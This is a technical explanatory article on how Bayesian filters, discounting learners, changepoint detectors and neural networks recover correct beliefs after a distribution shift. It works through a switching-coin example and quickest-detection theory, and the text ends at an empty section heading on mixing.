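# How quickly learning systems recover correct beliefs after a distribution shift

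## What counts as a belief, a shift and a recovery?

A system that learns from observation has expectations about its surroundings. When the surroundings change, those expectations stay wrong until the system has gathered enough new evidence to correct them. Control engineers have long studied this delay in equations that track a moving target, neuroscientists have studied it in people and rats, and machine-learning researchers now study it in neural networks.

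In this literature, a belief is the set of probabilities that a system assigns to the possible states or rules of its environment. These probabilities can be explicit, as when a forecasting program prints "rain, 80%", or implicit in the system's predictions, as when a network that only outputs the next word assigns probabilities to the candidate words.

A distribution shift is a change in the process that generates what the system observes. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines it as a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use, but doesn't specify when the change happens. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) does, placing drift at time t if the joint distribution of inputs and labels at t differs from the one at t+1. *Drift Happens* (2026) distinguishes several forms of change. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs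 changes but their relation to the labels stays the same. In label shift, the proportions of the labels change. In concept drift, the correct label for the same input changes, as when readers start to report as spam a newsletter they used to want. The simplest case has no inputs. A coin lands heads with probability 0.75, at some flip that probability drops to 0.25, and the learner sees only the results of the flips.

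Recovery time is the number of observations, or the clock time, from the shift until the belief error is back within a stated tolerance and stays there. The error has to stay there because a few lucky flips can bring it within tolerance only briefly. For data streams, *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug et al., 2022) uses a looser measure, the first step after a known drift at which average performance has returned to its old level.

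### The filter recursion

A filter is a rule that updates a belief about a hidden, changing state with each new observation. The exact version assumes a hidden Markov model, in which the state changes at random with fixed probabilities and each observation depends only on the current state. The coin has two states, A and B, with a 0.75 chance of heads in A and 0.25 in B. Between flips the state switches with probability q, say 0.01. The learner knows these probabilities but not the current state.

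Write b for the probability that the learner gives to state A. Each flip x takes b through two steps, which Bechhoefer (2015), in *Hidden Markov models for stochastic thermodynamics*, sets out for a model of just this two-state, two-symbol kind:

Predict: b⁻ = (1 − q) · b + q · (1 − b)

Update: b⁺ = b⁻ · P(x | A) / [ b⁻ · P(x | A) + (1 − b⁻) · P(x | B) ]

The predict step applies the transition rule to find the probability that the state is A now, adding the probability that it was A and stayed to the probability that it was B and moved. The update step multiplies each state's probability by its likelihood, the chance of seeing this flip in that state, and rescales so that the two probabilities add to one. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) derives both steps from the definition of belief as the probability of the state given all measurements so far, using Bayes' rule for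 the update and the law of total probability for the prediction. Under the Markov assumptions, the learner can discard the old flips and keep only b.

Suppose b is 0.9 and the next flip is tails. The predict step gives 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892 for A and 0.108 for B. Tails has likelihood 0.25 under A and 0.75 under B, so multiplying each probability by its likelihood gives 0.223 and 0.081. Dividing by their sum, 0.304, gives 0.734 for A and 0.266 for B. A second tail would lower the probability of A to 0.47, and a third would lower it to 0.23.

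The same step is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities. A belief of 0.9 is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in natural logarithms. The predict step shrinks this to 2.11, the tail subtracts log 3 = 1.10, and 1.01 remains. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, write the filter as the new evidence plus a discounted copy of the old log-odds. Near an even belief, the discount multiplies the old log-odds by 1 − 2q, which is 0.98 for the coin. However many heads have come before, the predicted log-odds cannot exceed log((1 − q)/q), which for the coin is 4.6, or odds of 99 to 1. Kilpatrick, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments*, point out that a learner with q = 0 adds up evidence without any discount, while one with q = ½ uses only the latest observation.

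Two further measures compare whole distributions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs assign to the same event, and it runs from 0 to 1. With two states, it equals the difference in b, so learners at 0.9 and 0.734 are 0.166 apart. The two coins' distributions over a single flip are 0.5 apart. If the true state is B, a learner at 0.734 is therefore off by 0.734 in its belief about the state but by only 0.367 in its predicted chance of heads.

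KL divergence is the average log-likelihood advantage, per observation, of the true distribution over a wrong one. Suppose a coin's true chance of heads is 0.25 and the wrong value is 0.75. Each tail favours the true value by 1.10, and each head favours the wrong value by the same amount. Three flips in four are tails on average, so the average advantage is 0.55. For the coin, KL divergence is therefore the average rate, in log-odds per flip, at which evidence accumulates against the old rule. Unlike total variation, it has no upper limit, and it generally depends on which distribution is true. Between chances of 0.25 and 0.5, it is 0.13 if 0.25 is true and 0.14 if 0.5 is true.

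### Three ways of being wrong after a change

Suppose first that the coin switches from A to B while the learner runs exactly the filter above. The learner is working correctly and its model allows for a switch, but it still favours A for some flips afterwards. Kilpatrick and colleagues find the same in a simulated ideal observer, whose belief typically doesn't match the state just after a change. In Bechhoefer's simulation, the state switches with probability 0.2 per step and 30% of the observations are wrong. The filter's confidence peaks at about 0.85, and after each switch its probability lags by an amount that depends on both the noise and the switching rate. This lag occurs because the evidence is noisy, and no learner that has only past observations can avoid it altogether.

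In a wrong start, the learner's model is right but its initial belief is wrong, say 0.99 for A when the coin has been in state B from the first flip. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) studies whether two filters given the same observations merge when one has the true starting belief and the other a false one. If they do, the filter is called stable. A shift can also produce a wrong start. If somebody swaps the coin once by hand, for reasons outside the model, and the old rules hold from then on, the belief left over from before the swap is a wrong start for the flips that follow.

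The worst case is a wrong model. Suppose the new coin lands heads one time in ten, and the learner has no state with that value. Its belief will move to B, the nearer of its two states, but any mixture of 0.75 and 0.25 is at least 0.25. Its forecast therefore stays at least 0.15 too high however many flips it sees, and this remaining error is called an error floor. A wrong switch probability can instead make recovery slow. With q = 0, a hundred flips in state A build up log-odds of about 55, and it then takes about a hundred flips in state B to get back to even.

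In *An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering under Model Misspecification*, González, Akyıldız and colleagues (2026) distinguish a wrong starting belief from wrong transition rules. A wrong starting belief introduces an error once, but a wrong transition rule can add a new error at every prediction, so forgetting old errors is not enough to correct the belief.

González and colleagues measure error as the distance to the belief of a filter with the correct model, not to the true state. By this measure, a learner that runs the exact filter through a switch that the model allows never has any error, even while it is wrong about the coin. Measured against the true state, it does have an error, but the tolerance then has to allow for misleading flips that occur by chance. A long run of heads can raise the coin filter's belief in A to 0.995, and two tails in a row, which occur one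 time in sixteen even when the state is A, lower it to 0.86.

### Where a learned system keeps its beliefs

The coin filter stores its belief in the variable b. Among learned systems, recurrent networks come closest to this. *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they and the related state space models compress the whole history into a state of fixed size. Each observation updates that state. A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, instead computes its expectations from the material in its input, called its context window, which grows up to some maximum length. A belief can also be held in the weights, the numbers set during training and left unchanged in ordinary use.

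There is decent evidence that "belief" describes something real in such networks, at least on toy problems. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes a transformer trained on sequences from a three-state hidden Markov model. An exact filter's beliefs on such data form a fractal pattern, and a linear projection of the trained transformer's activations closely resembled it. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), recurrent networks show the same geometry.

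Beliefs stored in a model's weights are harder to identify. *Internalized Experience* (2026) describes models that learned the rules of synthetic worlds in training and then had to predict the world's complete next state on 200 test questions. Accuracy was 98.7% for models trained on five types of action and 47.7% for those trained on twenty, although all the questions concerned the same five types. How well the weights store one rule can therefore depend on how many other rules they store.

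One flip of the coin changes b and lengthens the context, but it doesn't change the weights until somebody trains the network again. A single language model can therefore hold conflicting beliefs, having learned from training that coins are fair and from forty flips in its context that this one is not. Clearing the conversation removes the belief about this coin but leaves the one from training.

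### Two senses of forgetting

Papanicolaou (2014) writes in the lecture notes *Stochastic Analysis Seminar on Filtering Theory* that a stable filter will "forget" false starting assumptions as the first data get older. This forgetting is desirable, but in machine learning the word usually refers to a fault called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its skill at an old task as it trains on a new one.

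*Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines the fault generally as the loss of information from a learner's earlier state during an update, and proposes a test for it. The learner draws imaginary data from its own predictions and updates on them. These data contain no new information, so its prediction, averaged over all possible draws, should stay the same. The coin filter passes this test because its predicted belief of 0.892 falls to 0.734 after a tail (probability 0.304) and rises to 0.961 after a head (probability 0.696), which gives a weighted average of 0.892.

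Sanati and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that exact Bayesian updates always pass the test, even with a wrong model. The same filter can therefore forget a bad start completely while forgetting nothing in the sense the test measures. Networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, failed the test in every deep-learning setting the researchers tried. Training was also most efficient with a moderate amount of forgetting, which suggests that wanted and unwanted forgetting may be hard to separate in a network's weights.

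### Right predictions from a wrong state

Whether a system has recovered can depend on which of its outputs or internal quantities are checked. Papanicolaou retells a counterexample by Baxendale, Chigansky and Liptser that shows this clearly. A hidden state cycles from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1, with random waiting times that have the same distribution in every state. The learner sees only whether the state is odd or even, without any noise. Suppose states 1 and 3 are equally likely at the start, but the learner puts probability 0.9 on state 1 and 0.1 on state 3. Each jump moves both possibilities forward together, so the learner's nine-to-one odds never change and its belief always stays 0.4 in total variation from the correct one. Its forecasts of what it will see next are still as good as anyone's, because both possibilities lead to the same observations.

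In that example the error never makes predictions worse. Wen and colleagues study a more harmful gap, between the exact filter and a simpler update rule. They prove that, as switches become rarer, the gap between the two in log-odds at a suitably chosen input can grow without limit while the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities goes to zero. This happens because converting log-odds to probabilities flattens the extremes. Log-odds of 10 and 20 are probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.999999998, which no test of forecasts would tell apart. But the difference matters after a shift. A learner that simply added up evidence from the coin would need ten tails in a row to change sides from log-odds of 10, and nineteen from log-odds of 20.

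Wen and colleagues also prove that their two filters agree on average over sequences generated by the model itself. But the proof depends on windows without a switch being typical, and the rare windows with a switch contribute less and less to the average. Average agreement is therefore weak evidence that the filters agree on the observations right after a switch, which matter most for recovery.

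Large networks can also forecast accurately without representing the underlying structure correctly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict trajectories accurately, even in solar systems absent from its training data. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. These forces implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, and a different one for different slices of the data. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites a similar result for street maps, where models with near-perfect next-step accuracy often had no coherent internal map, produced invalid routes and broke down under small disturbances.

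A report of recovery therefore has to specify whether it measures the belief about the hidden state, the forecast of the next observation, or success at some task. Sanati and colleagues note that a learner can keep outdated beliefs and still perform well. An orbit model tested only on trajectories would count as fully recovered even if its implied law of gravity was still wrong, and the error would show only when someone used the model to calculate a force.

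## How long does an ideal learner need to recover?

The coin lands heads with probability 0.75 for the first 50 flips and 0.25 from flip 51 onwards. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed language models this sequence in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. An ideal learner needs anywhere from a handful of flips to several hundred to recover, depending mostly on what it assumes about changes in the coin's bias.

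Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for the average path, where each flip after the change counts as a quarter of a head and three quarters of a tail. Individual sequences vary around this path, sometimes widely.

### A learner that assumes a fixed coin

Suppose a Bayesian learner believes that the coin's bias never changes, and starts out considering every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. After any number of flips, the learner's belief is a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible biases that depends on two counts, α and β. Both start at 1. Each head adds 1 to α, each tail adds 1 to β, and the estimated chance of heads is α/(α + β).

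After the first 50 flips α averages 38.5 and β averages 13.5, so the estimate stands at 0.74. After m flips of the changed coin it is

(38.5 + 0.25m) / (52 + m) = 0.25 + 25.5 / (52 + m)

The last term is the error. The estimate crosses 0.5 when m reaches 50, but m must reach 458 for the estimate to come within 0.05 of the truth, and about 2,500 for it to come within 0.01. New flips dilute the old ones but never remove them from the average, so the delay grows with the number of flips before the change. If the coin had kept its first bias for 1,000 flips, the estimate would need about 9,000 more to come within 0.05.

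The whole delay comes from the learner's assumption that the coin has a single bias. If that assumption were true, an average over all the flips would be the right thing to compute, and the learner computes it correctly.

Even a learner that knows the bias is either 0.75 or 0.25 recovers slowly if it rules out a switch. It is the q = 0 filter of the previous section, which takes as long to undo its evidence as it took to build it up. At 0.549 nats per flip (a nat is one unit of log-odds in natural logarithms), the first 50 flips leave it at 27.5 nats, or odds of about 850 billion to one, in favor of the original bias, and it needs another 50 to get back to even. Four more flips then bring its forecast to within 0.05, because it has no new bias to estimate.

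Bordignon, Matta and Sayed (2020), in *Adaptive Social Learning*, derive the same result for any two hypotheses with symmetric divergences. If the old hypothesis was true for T observations, ordinary Bayesian updating needs about T more to abandon it. They also simulate a case with three hypotheses, in which a network of ten agents exchanges beliefs about whether the weather is sunny, cloudy or rainy. The true state changes from sunny to rainy at step 200. The agents keep believing "sunny" until about step 350, then switch to "cloudy", which is also wrong, and reach "rainy" only around step 550. Recovery therefore took about 350 steps, although the old state had lasted only 200.

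### Discounting old evidence

The simplest remedy is to let old evidence fade. Gupta and colleagues write this as a small change to the Beta counts. Before adding each new flip, the learner multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor γ, a number below 1:

α ← γα + 1 if heads, γα if tails

β ← γβ + 1 if tails, γβ if heads

A flip seen j steps ago now has weight γʲ. The two counts can't add up to more than 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 this limit is 10, so the learner is never surer than ten flips' worth of evidence allows.

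By flip 50 the memory is full and the estimate averages 0.75. After m flips of the new coin, the old flips hold a share γ^m of the total weight and the new ones hold the rest, so the average estimate is

0.75γ^m + 0.25(1 − γ^m) = 0.25 + 0.5γ^m

The error shrinks in proportion to γ^m. With γ = 0.9, the estimate crosses 0.5 on the 7th flip after the shift and comes within 0.05 of the true value on the 22nd. The learner that discounts nothing reaches the same points on the 50th and 458th flips. With discounting, recovery time does not depend on how many flips came before the shift, provided there were enough to fill the learner's memory.

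Discounting old flips leaves noise in the estimate however long the coin keeps its new bias. After enough flips, the estimate is a weighted average of past flips, with weight (1 − γ)γ^j on the flip j steps back. One flip has variance 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and the squared weights add up to (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). For γ = 0.9, the estimate has variance 0.1875 × 0.1/1.9, or 0.0099, and standard deviation 0.10. It varies about as much as a plain average of 19 flips.

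This matters for what "recovered" means. With γ = 0.9 the average path is within 0.05 after 22 flips, but the actual estimate lies more than 0.05 from the truth roughly six times in ten, even long afterwards. If recovery means getting within the tolerance and staying there, this learner never recovers to 0.05. It can only do so for a looser tolerance, or with a γ closer to 1. The following figures hold after a long stay in the old state:

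| Forgetting factor γ | Flips until the average estimate is within 0.05 | Standing noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 22 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 0.07 |
| 0.98 | 114 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 0.03 |

When γ is close to 1, the recovery time is about log(0.5/tolerance)/(1 − γ) and the variance of the noise is about 0.1875 × (1 − γ)/2. For a given tolerance, their product is constant because 1 − γ cancels, so halving the standard deviation of the noise quadruples the recovery time.

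Bordignon and colleagues meet the same trade-off with a learner that chooses between hypotheses. Their adaptive rule, for a single agent with two candidates, updates the log-odds r by

r ← (1 − δ) · r + δ · (log-likelihood ratio of the new observation)

where the step size δ is a small number set in advance. In a long stationary stretch r no longer grows without limit. It settles around the KL divergence, which is 0.549 for the coin. After a switch, its average slides towards −0.549 and passes zero when (1 − δ)^m = ½, which gives an adaptation time of about log 2/δ. With δ = 0.1 that is 6.6 flips, the point at which the forgetting-factor learner also crosses 0.5. The agreement is no accident, since both rules average past flips with the same exponentially fading weights.

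An agent may also start from a much worse belief than normal learning would produce. Bordignon and colleagues find in their general analysis that the adaptation time then grows only with the logarithm of how wrong the starting belief was.

An adaptive learner always has some chance of favouring the wrong hypothesis, even when nothing has changed for a long time. Bordignon and colleagues prove that this chance falls exponentially in 1/δ, where δ is the step size. Halving the step size doubles the adaptation time and, to leading order, squares the probability of error. For the coin at δ = 0.1, the learner favours the wrong hypothesis about 1% of the time. By contrast, doubling the delay of the estimating learner cuts its noise by less than a third. A slightly longer memory therefore helps much more with telling two known rules apart than with measuring an unknown number.

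### Expecting the coin to switch

A learner that models the switches can work out how much to discount old evidence, so nobody has to choose a forgetting factor. This learner is the hidden Markov filter from the previous section, with states A (0.75) and B (0.25) and switch probability q.

Write L for the log-odds of A, so that the odds are e^L. In these terms the predict step is

L⁻ = log [ ((1 − q)e^L + q) / ((1 − q) + q·e^L) ]

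When L is very large, the terms with e^L dominate and L⁻ approaches the cap, log((1 − q)/q), which is 4.6 for q = 0.01 and 6.9 for q = 0.001. The cap exists because the coin switches between flips with probability q, so even a learner that was certain about the coin at the last flip can be at most 1 − q sure about it at the next. A fixed-coin learner would have reached 27.5 after the 50 flips and kept climbing.

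The recovery time is roughly the cap divided by the rate of evidence. At 0.549 nats per flip, recovery takes about 8 flips with a cap of 4.6 nats and about 13 with a cap of 6.9 nats.

Running the recursion gives a somewhat shorter recovery time than the quick estimate. For q = 0.01, the average path in state A settles at log-odds of 4.28, a probability of 0.986, where the loss from each predict step cancels the gain from each flip. After the change, successive flips lower the probability of A to 0.96, 0.92, 0.85, 0.76, 0.64, 0.50 and 0.37, so the belief reverses on the 7th flip. For q = 0.001, it reverses on the 11th. The quick estimate is too long because it counts only the new evidence, while the predict step also pulls the belief towards even, most strongly when the learner is most confident. Wen and colleagues prove that this discount is weakest near an even belief, where it multiplies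 the log-odds by 0.98. Around log-odds of 4.28, it multiplies small differences in log-odds by 0.58. The first flip after the change lowers the log-odds by 1.10 nats, half from the evidence and half from the discount.

Recovery can be faster or slower in real sequences of flips. When q = 0.01, four tails in a row are enough to reverse the learner's belief, even after an unbroken run of heads, and about one change in three is followed immediately by four tails. While the coin is still in state A, four tails in a row also occur with probability 1/256 from any given flip, and the learner then reverses its belief even though the coin hasn't changed. A smaller q makes these false reversals less likely but delays the correct ones.

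The comparison of all these learners on the coin, again along the average path, looks like this:

| Learner | Flips until it favours the new side | Flips until its forecast is within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coin, bias unknown | 50 | 458 |
| Fixed coin, two known biases | 50 | 54 |
| Forgetting factor 0.9, bias unknown | 7 | 22 |
| Switching coin, q = 0.01, two known biases | 7 | 11 |
| Switching coin, q = 0.001, two known biases | 11 | 15 |

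The main difference between the learners is whether they allow for a switch. A learner that knows the two biases but rules out a switch still has a delay of 50 flips, and allowing for a switch removes most of that delay. The comparison is not quite fair, because only three of the five learners are given the values of the biases. The switching learner also doesn't stay within 0.05 on every flip, since two heads in a row push its forecast outside that range for a while.

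When the coin switches less often, each recovery takes longer, but the learner is wrong for a smaller share of flips. If the chance of switching on each flip is q = 0.01, the coin stays in a state for 100 flips on average, and the learner favors the wrong state for about 7 of them. At q = 0.001, it favors the wrong state for about 11 flips in 1,000. Recovery time grows only with the logarithm of the time between changes, while the fixed-coin learner's recovery time grows in proportion to it.

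### When the new bias is unknown

The switching filter needs a list of possible states. In most practical cases nobody can write one down, because the world may change to a state it has never been in before. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives an exact method for this case. It assumes that the data fall into separate stretches, each with its own parameters, and that the parameters before a change carry no information about those after it.

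The learner must now infer the run length, the number of observations since the last change. It keeps one hypothesis for each possible run length, with a probability and counts of only the heads and tails seen during that run. The prior probability of a change at each step is the hazard H. If changes come at random once every λ steps on average, H is constant at 1/λ.

When a new flip arrives, every hypothesis first states how likely that flip was, given the counts in its own run. Call this π(r) for run length r, and w(r) for the weight of the hypothesis before the flip. The learner then splits each weight between two continuations:

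Growth: w(r + 1) = w(r) · π(r) · (1 − H)

Change: w(0) = sum over all r of w(r) · π(r) · H

Under growth, the run becomes one flip longer. Under change, the run ends with this flip and a new one begins with the next, so the learner adds up the weights of all the change hypotheses and assigns the total to run length zero. It then divides all the weights by their sum to turn them into probabilities. It adds the flip to the counts of each run that continued and gives the empty run the original prior, here one head and one tail. To forecast the next flip, it averages the forecasts of all the runs, weighted by their probabilities.

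Old data can therefore lose their influence abruptly. While the long run has most of the weight, the forecast uses all the data since the last change. Once nearly all the weight shifts to a short run, the flips before it have almost no influence. A forgetting factor instead discards good data when nothing has changed and retains stale data after a change.

Suppose that 38 of the first 50 flips were heads, that H is 0.01, and that a quarter of the flips after the change are heads. After 12 of these flips, they are 65 times as likely under a run that began right at the change as under the old run. The prior odds against a change at that exact point are 99 to 1, so the old run is still more probable. After 16 flips the ratio is 218, and the new run is more probable. The odds are even after about 13 flips. Runs that start a flip or two earlier or later add a little support for a change, so the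 true figure is slightly lower. If the learner knew the coin's bias before and after the change, the odds would be even after 8.4 flips.

The extra 5 flips come from two effects of almost equal size. First, the new run starts with its probability spread over all possible biases, which by the 12th flip makes its log-likelihood 1.2 nats lower than if it had started with the correct bias. Second, the new tails lower the old run's estimate of the probability of heads, so it predicts later tails slightly better, which reduces the new run's advantage by another 1.2 nats.

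Adams and MacKay tested the method on several real datasets, including 4,050 measurements of nuclear magnetic response taken during the drilling of a well. A jump in the mean of these measurements marks a new layer of rock. With λ set to 250, the run length's drops to zero matched the jumps well. The forecast's error bars widened immediately after each one, as they should, because a learner that has just discarded its old data has little left to base a forecast on.

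The exact method takes more computation with every observation, because each one adds another run length to track. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least likely run lengths once their total probability falls below a threshold such as one in ten thousand. The average work per step then stays constant, at about the expected length of a run. Fearnhead and Liu arrived at the same recursion independently in 2007, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013).

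### The limit on detection speed

In principle, a better learner could recover faster than any of these. Quickest change detection, a branch of statistics that grew out of industrial quality control, provides a way to work out how much faster. It studies a narrower task than tracking a belief, in which a procedure monitors a stream of observations and raises an alarm when the data suggest that the distribution has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations from the change to the alarm.

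A procedure that raises the alarm at every flip has no delay but is useless. The theory therefore limits how often false alarms may occur, usually by requiring an average of at least M observations before a false alarm when nothing changes. The goal is to find the procedure with the shortest delay that meets this requirement.

The delay depends on when the change comes and on what came just before it, and there are two standard ways to account for this. Lorden proposed the stricter one in 1971, which takes the average delay for the worst moment of change and the worst possible run of observations before it. Pollak's 1985 version also takes the worst moment, but averages over the earlier observations, given that no false alarm has occurred yet. Lorden's early work on the problem grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and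 Tartakovsky, 2024).

For both measures the smallest achievable delay has the same leading term. The survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, gives it, for independent observations with known distributions before and after, as

delay ≈ log M / D

where D is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old. For the coin with one false alarm per 1,000 flips, this is 6.9/0.549, or about 13 flips.

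The numerator accounts for misleading evidence that arises by chance. If the coin has not changed, the probability that the flips from any given point onwards will ever make a change look M times as likely as no change is at most 1/M. But M flips contain M possible starting points, so misleading evidence of about log M nats turns up roughly once in that time. A procedure that acted on weaker evidence would raise false alarms too often. After a change, genuine evidence accumulates at D nats per flip, so it takes about (log M)/D flips to stand out.

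Small changes are hard to catch because D is in the denominator. If the coin moved only from 0.55 to 0.45, D would be 0.020 and the delay about 344 flips. Xie and colleagues show a simulated stream whose mean shifts at observation 500 by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see in a plot of the data. A detector with a threshold of 2 caught the shift 60 observations after it happened. A threshold of 1 would have caught it sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

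That detector is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total W of the log-likelihood ratios in favour of a change, and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative:

W ← max(0, W + log-likelihood ratio of the new observation)

CUSUM raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold, which is log M to first order. It avoids the fixed-coin Bayesian's mistake of accumulating evidence for the old distribution, because it resets W to zero whenever it would go negative. A thousand ordinary flips therefore leave it no further from an alarm than ten do.

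Page proposed his rule without proving it optimal. Lorden showed that it is as good as any other in the limit of very rare false alarms, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure at every false-alarm rate. Ritov gave another proof in 1990. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) cites both proofs.

The optimum for the coin can be calculated exactly. Every log-likelihood ratio is plus or minus log 3, so CUSUM is a counter that goes up by one for a tail and down by one for a head, but never below zero. While the coin favours heads, the counter takes 716 flips on average to reach 5 and 2,172 to reach 6. Once the coin favours tails, it takes an average of 9.0 flips to get from zero to 5 and 11.0 to get from zero to 6. The lowest possible worst-case average delay is therefore 11 flips for any procedure whose false alarms are at least 2,172 flips apart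 on average. The formula gives 14 here because it keeps only the term that dominates as M grows, and for this coin the terms it drops would lower the result by almost exactly three flips. At one false alarm per 1,000 flips, the true optimum is therefore closer to 9.5 flips than to 13.

Exact answers have been much harder to find under Pollak's measure. Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, claims to solve the problem at every false-alarm rate, where earlier general results held only in the limit. He describes a procedure by the probability that it has not yet raised an alarm after each possible history, which makes finding the best procedure a linear optimisation problem. For some models with two outcomes, like the coin, he obtains closed formulas. In one of these models, the best procedure is strictly better than any procedure of a standard type that uses a constant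 threshold. The paper appeared only this autumn, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

### Why the detection limit looks like the log-odds cap

The switching filter needed about log(1/q)/D flips to reverse, and the best detector needs about log(M)/D flips to raise an alarm. At q = 0.001 and M = 1,000, both formulas give 13 flips. Writing out a Bayesian learner for a single change shows why they match.

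Suppose that the coin changes once, with probability q at each flip, and never changes back. Let O be the odds that it has already changed, and Λ the likelihood ratio of the latest flip, which is 3 for a tail and 1/3 for a head. The predict step adds the chance that the change has just happened, and the update step multiplies by Λ:

O ← (O + q) / (1 − q) · Λ

Now measure the odds in units of q, writing R = O/q, and let q be small:

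R ← (R + 1) · Λ

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a well-known alternative to CUSUM. It adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible moments of change, whereas CUSUM looks for the single most likely one. Xie and colleagues report that Shiryaev–Roberts also reaches the optimal delay to leading order when it raises the alarm at R = M. If q = 1/M, then R = M means O = 1, so the detector raises the alarm just when the Bayesian's odds of a change reach even.

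Both log(1/q) and log M set how much evidence is needed before the learner responds to a change. In the filter, log(1/q) is the prior improbability of a change at any particular flip, which the evidence must outweigh before the belief shifts. In the detector, log M is the strength of coincidence that someone has chosen to tolerate. A Bayesian whose world changes once in 1,000 flips is about as cautious as a detector allowed one false alarm in 1,000, although the detector's rate is chosen rather than a property of the world.

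The match isn't exact. Wen and colleagues point out that Pollak's single, irreversible change is similar to a state that switches back and forth, but not the same, and the optimality proofs cover only the single change. A filter can also lower its forecast a little after the second tail and a little more after the third, whereas a detector gives no signal until it raises an alarm. The detection limit is therefore best read as the rough timescale on which any learner must work to avoid being misled too often. Limits on total forecasting loss, or regret, come from a separate theory.

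### What estimating the new bias adds

The limit above assumes that the procedure knows the new distribution in advance. If it doesn't, it has to use an estimate. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) names three solutions. In 2005, Lorden and Pollak proposed estimating the new parameters only from observations before the current one, so that no flip counts as evidence for a hypothesis it helped to choose. Lai's 1998 scheme uses a generalised likelihood ratio, which replaces the unknown new value with the one that best fits the data. A later variant searches for that value only within a window of recent observations.

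Before the alarm, not knowing the coin's new bias slows the learner only modestly. In the worked example, the loss was 1.2 nats of evidence, or a little over two flips. This loss grows only as half the logarithm of the number of flips since the change, and each additional unknown parameter adds a similar amount.

Estimating the new bias accurately takes longer than detecting the change. A learner that correctly drops its old data 13 flips after the change has only those 13 flips from which to estimate the new bias, so the standard error of its estimate is √(0.1875/13), or 0.12. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes 75 flips, counted from the change, and reducing it to 0.025 takes 300. Even a learner told exactly when the change happened would need as many flips, because the limit is how much information the flips contain.

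Detection time therefore grows much more slowly than estimation time as the requirements tighten. Reducing false alarms tenfold adds log 10/0.549, or about 4 flips, to the detection delay, while estimating the new bias ten times more precisely takes a hundred times as many flips. Which of the two accounts for most of the recovery time depends on whether the world returns to a state the learner already knows. If the coin only alternates between 0.75 and 0.25, the learner just has to recognise the switch, which takes around ten flips. If each bias is new, the learner must also estimate it, which takes longer than detecting the change.

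A learner with a forgetting factor recovers almost as quickly as one that knows when the change happened. To keep its long-run noise down to 0.05, it needs γ of about 0.974, and its average estimate then takes 88 flips to come within 0.05 of the new bias, compared with 75 flips for the learner that knows the changepoint. It falls behind later because its noise stays at 0.05, while a learner that has found the changepoint keeps every flip since then. After 300 flips, that learner's error is half as large.

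## When does a filter forget a wrong starting belief?

The switching-coin filter recovers within about ten flips for two reasons. The coin sometimes switches, so old evidence loses its value, and heads are more common in one state than in the other, so new evidence can correct the belief. Many hidden Markov models have only one of these features, and in a few, the filter can fail to recover even though the hidden state keeps changing. Mathematicians who study filter stability try to work out in which models a filter is sure to recover from a wrong starting belief, and how quickly it does so.

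Two filters run the same correct model on the same observations, but one starts from μ, the true distribution of the hidden state, and the other from a wrong distribution ν. Their beliefs differ by a total variation distance d. The filter is stable if the average of d goes to zero as observations arrive, for every permitted pair of μ and ν. The average is taken over observation sequences generated from μ, since those are the ones a learner will meet. Kim and Mehta (2023), in *Variance Decay Property for Filter Stability*, list several other versions of the definition, which replace d with KL divergence or with chi-square divergence, the average squared difference between 1 and the ratio of the two beliefs. According to *Duality Theory for Filter Stability in Hidden Markov Models* (2026), the chi-square version is the strongest of the standard ones and implies the KL and total variation versions.

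None of these definitions limits how long recovery takes, so a stable filter can still take a million observations to recover. McDonald and Yüksel (2019), in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*, therefore look for exponential stability, in which each step multiplies the average distance by at most a fixed factor α below 1. Reducing the average distance from d to a tolerance ε then takes at most log(d/ε)/log(1/α) steps.

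A filter can forget a wrong starting belief in two ways. The hidden process may mix, which means that its current state depends less and less on where it began, or the observations may reveal the state whatever the learner first believed. Mixing alone does not guarantee that the filter forgets, even though one might expect informative observations to correct the belief and uninformative ones to leave mixing to erase it. *Forgetting of the initial condition for the filter* (Douc, Moulines and Ritov, 2007) gives a counterexample. The hidden state is a fresh toss of a fair coin at every step, so it does not depend on earlier tosses at all. The learner observes only whether each toss matched the one before. It has to work out each toss from the previous one, so if it is wrong about the first toss, it will be wrong about all the others.

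### When the hidden state mixes

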